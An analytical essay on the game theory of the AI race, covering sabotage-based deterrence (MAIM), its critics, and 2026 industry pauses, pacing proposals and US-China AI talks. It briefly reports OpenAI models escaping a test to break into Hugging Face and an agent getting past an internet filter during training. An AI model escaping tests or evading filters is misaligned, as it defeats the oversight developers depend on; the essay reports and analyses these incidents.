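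The reasoning starts with a state that uses AI systems to design better AI systems without human help, a process called an intelligence recursion. The state may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the result, and everyone is in danger if it doesn't. Its rivals are threatened either way, so they will act before the project finishes. They might first quietly corrupt the training of a new model, then launch open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. A government that foresees this has little reason to start the project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a standoff may come about by default, since governments could start policing themselves merely because they fear provoking an attack.

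*Superintelligence Strategy* claims both that states will behave this way and that they should make the arrangement more stable. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher on AI policy, separates the prediction from the recommendation and breaks the prediction into three steps for the case in which America leads. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone gets superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happens too, a 60 per cent chance that America will back down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. Rapoport would have asked where the numbers came from, but they show that a prediction can be improbable even when each step is likely.

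The comparison with nuclear deterrence is looser than the name suggests. Under MAD a state holds back because its victim could still retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as the value that victory must have before a first strike is worthwhile. If π is the chance of disarming the enemy completely, *D* the damage from retaliation and *I* the cost of the attack, that value is

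*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

With *D* at 100 and *I* at 1, victory must be worth about 12 to justify a strike with a 90 per cent chance of working, and 910 to justify one with a 10 per cent chance. Hidden submarines keep the peace stable by keeping π low. In the paper's model of the AI race, by contrast, waiting no longer keeps a country safe, because the loser has nothing left to retaliate with and is ruined as well if the winner loses control of its system. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls the result a "suicide region", in which both governments know the technology is unsafe and race anyway.

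But waiting is useless only against a rival that will go ahead regardless, as "if we don't build it, they will" assumes. The political scientist James Fearon doubts the other half of the argument, that losing an AI race would leave a state without a second strike. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that even a state with far better AI could not count on destroying every enemy warhead, because it could never test such an attack and the defender could use decoys and disconnect its systems from outside networks. Karl Mueller of RAND replies in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe. A government might therefore attack because it wrongly thinks its deterrent is about to fail.

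### What rivals would have to see and believe

The most systematic criticism comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence and wants governments to halt its development. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists the conditions a threat must meet to deter a state. There must be a line that the state has to cross before it can commit the forbidden act, and others must be able to define that line clearly and detect when a state crosses it. The threatened state must believe that its rivals are able and willing to carry out the sabotage. The damage must outweigh what the state hopes to gain, and the state must care about gains and losses at all.

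MIRI thinks the line itself is the weakest point. AI takes over research gradually, so a company can approach full automation in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Even developers can't predict how capable their next model will be, and a foreign government has to rely on spies' reports. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than the proposal's supporters admit. *Superintelligence Strategy* replies that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI considers this circular, since a state has to be able to detect an activity before it can credibly threaten to punish it.

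Whether sabotage would do enough damage is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that winning is worth *W*, that a sabotaged attempt costs *K*, and that holding back is worth nothing either way. A state that cares about the average result will hold back only if sabotage works with a probability above

*W* / (*W* + *K*)

If the gain from winning is ten times the loss from a ruined project, sabotage has to succeed more than 91 per cent of the time to be a deterrent. MIRI doubts that it could. Developers can restart from a saved copy of a model, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably hit only 11 per cent of those it might have reached. America and China often sabotage each other in the opening round of Root's model and in the AI war games that MIRI cites. In the war games, both carry on more slowly.

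A state could raise *K* by threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI. If the punishment is as bad as winning is good, sabotage needs to work only half the time. But threatening those targets turns a threat to stop a project into a threat of war. Risk aversion may help, as MIRI concedes, since a government might decline a bet that looks good on average.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised an even simpler objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, written for RAND. As Hendrycks later summarised it, a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. In that case *K* is close to zero, and only certain sabotage would deter a state. They also feared that each side would study the other's laboratories with near-paranoid attention, in what they called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

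In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that most of these dangers come from racing towards superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They say deterrence doesn't need an exact line. For instance, American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. They expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to react. They add that threats can be useful even against a determined racer, who would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose less dangerous methods.

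Hendrycks and Khoja answer the charge that MAIM lacks MAD's safeguards by saying that MAIM was never meant to rest on retaliation. They compare it to America's attacks on Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is honest but not reassuring, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas America and China both do. They also respond to *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, in which Wildeford and Delaney doubted that either country could get far enough ahead to frighten the other into such attacks, since the two were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion could turn a gap of months into an unbridgeable one.

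The practical question in this dispute is whether to protect data centres. Nuclear strategists came to think peace was safest when cities were exposed and missiles were protected, because each side could then retaliate but neither could escape retaliation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty kept cities exposed. In MAIM, a data centre resembles a city because the threat of an attack on it restrains its owner. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise against hardening data centres in ways that look like a drastic escalation. But once AI helps run a country's defences, its data centres resemble missile silos, and leaving them exposed invites a first strike.

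Some RAND analysts take the second view. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says that MAIM reverses MAD's logic, because MAD depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike. He recommends that America and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, and disperse and protect their systems. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to make American AI hard to disable. Mazarr's case depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment gives one side a decisive lead. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that it could arrive suddenly, two well-protected projects would be free to race.

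Jervis's conditions explain why the choice is so hard. In another chapter of Kreps and colleagues' volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe note that AI's military and civilian uses are often identical, so an inspector would have to see a rival's military and commercial secrets to tell them apart. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military systems recognisable, for example with distinct hardware or watermarks. That would ease the part of the security dilemma that comes from confusing defence with attack, but it would help less with a general-purpose system that can design both vaccines and weapons.

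A leading state might also try to show that it wouldn't abuse its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this by reversing a standard game in which a defender tries to prove that it will fight. The leader signals that it will respect its rival's sovereignty, and the rival decides whether to start a preventive war. Suppose the rival would lose 100 if the leader abused its power and 30 by going to war. It attacks if it thinks the chance of abuse is above 30 per cent. A promise alone won't lower that estimate much, for the reason Aumann gave about promises in a stag hunt. The signal has to be one that a leader planning conquest would lose too much by sending. Delaney mentions the possibility of building an AI that refuses to help overthrow foreign governments, but he doubts that America would constrain itself so tightly.

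### Leaders who are not rational actors

All these proposals depend on sensible leaders. In July 2026 the American writer Robert Wright argued in NonZero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* that foreign policy experts simply assume leaders will be sensible. He called this habit "rational actorism", a naive faith in human rationality.

Wright based his example on a real event that OpenAI had just disclosed. Its own models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Hugging Face did not know at first who was responsible. Wright imagined a criminal or terrorist group using a similar system to black out part of America. In his scenario, hawks in Washington blame China on thin evidence, a president retaliates against China's power grid, China hits back, and the exchange becomes a shooting war. He thought this unlikely within a year or two,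 but likely enough to justify a serious effort to prevent it.

Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* answered that America was unlikely to blame China wrongly for such an attack, and that cyber retaliation has usually stayed limited. Someone well known in AI policy told Wright privately that officials wouldn't jump to a conclusion. Wright replied that both assumed a president who appoints competent intelligence officers and listens to them. He pointed to a *Wall Street Journal* report in which a senior official described President Trump as in "revenge mode" while bombing Iran. He also thinks Americans wrongly imagine Xi Jinping as free to pursue China's interests coolly, when nationalism at home may sometimes compel him to act.

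Wright admits that two replies to a social media post are weak evidence for a theory about experts. His scenario also requires less irrationality than he suggests. A leader who values revenge can be consistent, and may even strengthen deterrence, because nobody would doubt that he would retaliate. The strategists Amadae describes were looking for this credibility. The problem arises when the leader is wrong about whom to punish.

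The difficulty of tracing sabotage is a serious problem for MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja say it doesn't matter whether a victim can trace the sabotage, because the prospect of losing the project deters anyway. This may be true before an attack, but afterwards a government whose data centre has failed must decide whether the cause was a rival, a criminal, an accident or its own AI, and covert sabotage is designed to hide the cause.

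The Cuban missile crisis gives Joshi some support. Kennedy's advisers had agreed in advance that America would bomb any site that shot down a U-2 over Cuba. When this happened on 27 October, they wrongly took it for a deliberate escalation by Moscow, and several wanted to go ahead with the bombing. Kennedy decided to wait, whereas a president set on revenge would have kept to the plan.

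## What AI companies and governments have done

Kennedy had a bombing plan and advisers who wanted to carry it out, so his decision to wait is good evidence of what he wanted. AI companies and governments have also had chances since 2023 to race or hold back. Their choices reveal something about their payoffs only if one first settles what each explanation predicts. Otherwise, almost any announcement will seem to confirm the theory one already holds.

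A selfish company in a prisoner's dilemma would talk about caution, since talking is easy and might slow its rivals, but it would give up nothing important. A company in a stag hunt would hold back once it had assurances that its rivals would too. If a rival paused, a selfish company would carry on, while a hostile one would use the pause to damage the rival, even if that also did itself some harm. A company might also stop because its own systems had gone wrong, or because a joint slowdown would protect the market leaders' profits.

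| What drives the company | While rivals race | Once rivals have verifiably stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish gain, in a prisoner's dilemma | Talks about caution and races | Races |
| Fear of rivals, in a stag hunt | Races and asks for assurances | Stops |
| Hostility | Races and pays to set rivals back | Uses the pause to damage them |
| Trouble with its own systems | Stops until it has fixed them | Stops until it has fixed them |
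| A cartel of market leaders | Asks for rules that bind everyone | Slows down with them and keeps newcomers out |

The rivals of a leading company have never all stopped in a way that outsiders could check, so no leading company has yet faced the situation in the right-hand column. The evidence so far comes from the middle column, where a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt look most alike.

### From the 2023 letter to the Mythos delay

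In a March 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted mutual restraint, with a pause that included all the main developers and that outsiders could verify. No leading developer agreed. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

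In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks a pause in 2023 "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. If other developers agreed, they saw little to gain from a joint pause and weren't in the prisoner's dilemma that their behavior seems to suggest. However, Amodei gave this explanation three years later, and it helps justify his own decision not to pause.

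Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in April 2023 that his company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. He had not accepted the proposed pause, but outsiders could also easily have mistaken ordinary business for restraint.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge in its safety policy to stop development if its safeguards fell behind its models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that thought restraint was best whatever its rivals did would have had no reason to make this change, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt would. The condition about a lead fits fear somewhat better than greed, because a company that raced only to avoid being overtaken could stop once it was well ahead. However, the condition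 is weak evidence of motive because Anthropic gave up nothing by stating it.

Anthropic's next step is harder to explain as cheap talk. In October, Amodei wrote that the company had held back its model Mythos from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. If that is right, the act of restraint that set the company back most began in the same month it gave up its pledge. But only Anthropic knows how much it lost by waiting, and Amodei made the claim months later in defence of the company's record. Developers also hold back models for other reasons, such as a shortage of computing power to run them.

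In June Anthropic promised to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches, a sceptical blog, dismissed this as a promise the company would never have to keep, since at least one rival would always refuse. Both sincere and insincere players in a stag hunt would make this promise, so it isn't evidence of whether Anthropic is sincere.

### Pauses after accidents

In July 2026, employees of AI companies wrote a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, calling for slower AI progress. Amodei later used the same title for his own proposal. That month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. AI companies then began to stop some activities.

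OpenAI paused some of the training that prepares models for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic described its measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, after another OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training and consulted an outside chatbot, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models altogether. Together with the Mythos delay and a later one at Anthropic, the main pauses of 2026 were:

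| Start | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | About four months |
| August | OpenAI | Some training of models for release | Two weeks |
| August | Anthropic | External cyber tests and riskier training exercises | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Until it trusted new safeguards |
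| November | Anthropic | The main training run of its next frontier model | At least six weeks |

The August and September pauses followed trouble with the companies' own systems, and neither company waited for its rivals to stop first. An airline that grounds its planes after a crash is protecting itself from another crash, not cooperating with other airlines, and a purely selfish airline might do the same.

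The pauses count against the crudest version of the racing argument, that no company can ever risk stopping. OpenAI later said that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Its competitors were still working during the pause. No outsider has measured the effect, and a company has a reason to make it sound large.

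Regulators may also have influenced the companies. Reuters reported on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. But President Trump opposed a slowdown, and Congress passed no law requiring one, so accidents seem a better explanation than government pressure for most of what the companies did.

Some of the strongest evidence of sincere fear comes from individuals. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic before his shares vested, which a person who cared only about money would not have done. Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* recounts that he wrote on 8 September that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that by late November many employees at both companies believed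 that the most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

Disagreement like this makes it hard to treat a company as one player, and resignations can make its next decision less cautious. If 30 of 100 researchers want to stop and 10 of those 30 leave, the share who want to stop falls from 30 to 22 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind.

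### Amodei's proposal and the replies

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He gave two reasons, both about the danger of racing: AI had begun to speed up AI development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a swarm of badly aligned agents might do. He worried that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. In the models' terms, he now expected more harm from haste, perhaps enough to make the race a stag hunt for him.

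His plan has three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access that employees have, as bank supervisors sometimes have inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step on its own. A company in a stag hunt needs verification, so this was a sensible place to start, and it was also the least demanding of the three steps.

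Altman agreed within hours and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the general direction. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had already delayed a model, Muse, over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His position makes sense if each company's accidents mainly hurt that company, because each can then manage its own risks. It would also suit a company trying to catch up. World Journal's *AI的囚徒困境 惟賴默契與互信*, a commentary in a Chinese-language newspaper, attributes the objections of Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia to self-interest.

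On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. Nobody can enforce it in court. Without penalties it would be useless in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt it might help, much as the name "Community Game" led the Stanford students to cooperate more.

### Were the pledges kept?

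The companies partly kept their promises. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the assessors good choices and credits OpenAI for bringing them in voluntarily, but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented it as a way of meeting the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge.

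Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has also begun working with evaluators. Mowshowitz judges in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has delivered everything it promised, because even a well-meaning laboratory has trade secrets to protect. Inspectors of military AI would face this problem on a larger scale.

Anthropic gave internal data to METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and let it interview staff. In November, METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted much of the report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster, but he accepted that the redactions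 made METR's work harder to check.

The finding looks bad for a company whose head was calling for a slowdown, so Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR publish it. Investors, who would soon be able to buy Anthropic's shares, may have taken the finding as good news.

OpenAI tried another kind of openness by publishing how its models' "perplexity" had changed over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that could only narrow each word down to ten equally likely choices would have a perplexity of 10. OpenAI wants to use the figure, along with other tests, to set thresholds that no developer may pass without proving its safeguards. Companies could use such a measure to check on one another. But a company could also learn from it that it had fallen just behind, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, that knowledge is dangerous when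 a race is close.

### A six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of a new model from November to January. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage in building a model. He said the company needed the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no accident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved staff from making models more capable to making them safer, more than 100 of them according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. The company will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on more capable successors.

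This comes closer than the earlier pauses to restraint for its own sake. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. But UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continue and will make up part of the lost time.

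The delay looks smaller beside METR's finding. Even if Anthropic stopped all development for six weeks a year, working twice as fast in the other 46 would get as much done as 92 weeks at its old speed. A company can therefore move more slowly than it planned but faster than it did before. Amodei's critics and defenders can both cite true figures if they don't say which comparison they mean.

Part of the work would also pay for itself. A developer whose model is stolen loses the product it sells, so even a selfish company might wait six weeks for better security.

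Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the dates. Tech Trenches points out that the company is the only source for both the original schedule and the new one, and that it will decide for itself when the safety work is good enough. Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule changed in some way, because a false statement in the prospectus would carry legal risk. Anthropic released new versions of its products on 9 November and raised $81.3 billion when its shares began trading ten days later. The shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning the delay made headlines. Investors don't seem to have feared the delay, but the rise doesn't prove that they liked it, because index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason.

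According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, commercial rivals seldom hold back, so there is reason to want better evidence than a company's word. Scientists agreed to limits on early genetic engineering at the Asilomar conference in 1975, but Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died.

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, a weak source that reprints market commentary. These releases do little to show whether rivals exploited the delay. Google must have started training the models before Anthropic's investors heard about any delay, and a company that was behind would also hurry in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium. The relevant evidence is what Google and OpenAI trained between November and January, which outsiders may not find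 out until the resulting models appear.

### Safety or a cartel?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, has accused the companies of greed. In September, according to World Journal, he said mockingly that the leading companies were pretending to need a suspension of antitrust law in order to form a cartel. After Amodei's November essay, he called the plan "regulatory capture", in which companies get the government to write rules that suit them. He argued that large laboratories can afford the fixed costs of audits and risk assessments, but the many businesses that build small custom models can't.

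A cartel is a group of sellers who agree to hold back so that they can all charge more. Its members face a prisoner's dilemma because each would gain by secretly selling more, but everyone outside the cartel is better off if they cheat. Cooperation between AI companies therefore isn't necessarily good. Cartels tend to fall apart, so their members benefit when a government enforces the agreement, and Amodei does ask for the law to bind everyone.

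He also wrote that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". A company could say this whether it was honest or trying to organise a cartel. American courts distrust agreements between competitors to limit competition for the public's safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defence from a society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings.

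Anthropic had an obvious interest in freezing the race in September. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning at the time and preparing to sell shares. Amodei promised that developers would keep their commercial advantage under coordinated pacing. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but he thinks the company in front shouldn't set the pace, whatever Amodei's motives are.

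The details of the plan fit the cartel theory less well. Amodei wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to help build the next one. A 90-day wait would allow about four such rounds a year, even if training took no time at all, compared with 26 under Anthropic's own 14-day rule. The companies at the frontier would feel this most, and a start-up that adapts an existing model for hospitals would hardly notice. Sacks's point about fixed costs applies better to the audits, and there it depends on whether Congress exempts small models. (Some safety researchers would not want it to, because people can strip the safeguards from small models they have downloaded.)

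A cartel member would also wait for the others before holding back. Anthropic delayed its training run before asking for a law, though losing six weeks might be a good investment if it helped pass a law that protected the company for years.

Nvidia and Meta's opposition does little to show whether a slowdown would be honest or a cartel, because either would cost them money. The sharp fall in share prices that World Journal describes after the September proposal doesn't show much either. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded at the time, so investors were judging what a slowdown would do to other companies.

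### Washington and Beijing

Trump answered Amodei's proposal by saying that a slowdown would hand America's lead to China. Chinese officials rejected the proposal as a delaying tactic by American AI giants, according to World Journal. Each government thought slowing down would help the other, as one would expect in a prisoner's dilemma or in a stag hunt between players who don't trust each other.

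After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, the White House announced that the United States and China would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but added that the two sides should have no illusions about their differences (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

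Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the November 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Also on 19 November, Trump told other leaders that America would oppose "anything to control or stifle" AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

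None of these agreements requires either country to develop AI more slowly. Two governments that both intend to race can still benefit from an incident channel, like the direct line of 1963, because neither wants a war over a misunderstanding. Generals in both countries also have their own reasons to keep machines from giving orders. The talks are therefore good evidence that the game isn't zero-sum, but they are little help in predicting whether either side would stop if the other did.

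The United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists those limits among the disputes the leaders left unresolved. Tightening them was the most hostile-looking act, because the United States gives up sales to hold China back, as a hostile player would. But a government with no ill will might accept the same loss if it feared what China would do with the most powerful AI.

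Anthropic's view of China mixes fear with rivalry. In a policy paper about 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Amodei's plan combines talks with China and continued limits on chips. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that the plan is meant to keep China behind permanently.

China's conduct is no easier to interpret. Xi warned in July about losing control of AI and called for international rules, and in Shenzhen he told Trump that the two countries should keep the technology under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). He may well mean it, since an AI system that escaped its developers would also threaten the Communist Party's control. He has also promoted open models that other countries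 can download. These could spread the benefits of AI, as he says, and also weaken American companies that charge for their models.

### What would tell the motives apart?

World Journal calls the situation a set of prisoner's dilemmas, in which nobody will slow down without a firm assurance that the others won't take advantage. If such an assurance would be enough to make them slow down, the situation is a set of stag hunts instead. Financial Express says that every company may prefer a more cautious industry but none wants to be cautious alone, which is true in both games. No company's conduct has yet shown which game it is playing.

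OpenAI talks like a player in a stag hunt. In November it complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. It wants common standards so that careful developers don't lose out, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Amodei's position is less clear. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might get there first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. A pause that included everyone would remove only the first reason. Mowshowitz therefore wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if all the relevant parties joined. This is Amadae's question of whether a player would cooperate if the other side already had.

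An answer would still be only talk. An action is evidence of a company's motive to the extent that it is more likely under that motive than under another. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be worried about catastrophe or to care only about profit. If a worried company would announce a six-week delay 60 per cent of the time, and a profit-seeking one would do so 40 per cent of the time for the good publicity, the announcement raises the probability that the company is worried only from 50 to 60 per cent. Now suppose evaluators confirm that the company has delayed for six months while rivals kept training. If a worried company might do this 20 per cent of the time and a profit-seeking one 2 per cent of the time, the probability rises from 50 to 91 per cent.

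Other observations could help distinguish between the remaining explanations. A company that is only repairing its own systems should resume when the repairs are done, whatever its rivals are doing. One that fears its rivals should hold back for longer when evaluators report that the others have stopped. A company that wants safety should accept rules that bind only the largest developers, while one that wants a cartel should resist them. A hostile company would spend money to hold back a rival that had already stopped and was no longer a threat.

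The first chance to check whether profit explains Anthropic's behavior comes in January. The company has said it will extend its delay if its safety work isn't good enough by then. If it does so while Google and OpenAI are training larger models, and evaluators can confirm both facts, profit would be a poor explanation for the extension.
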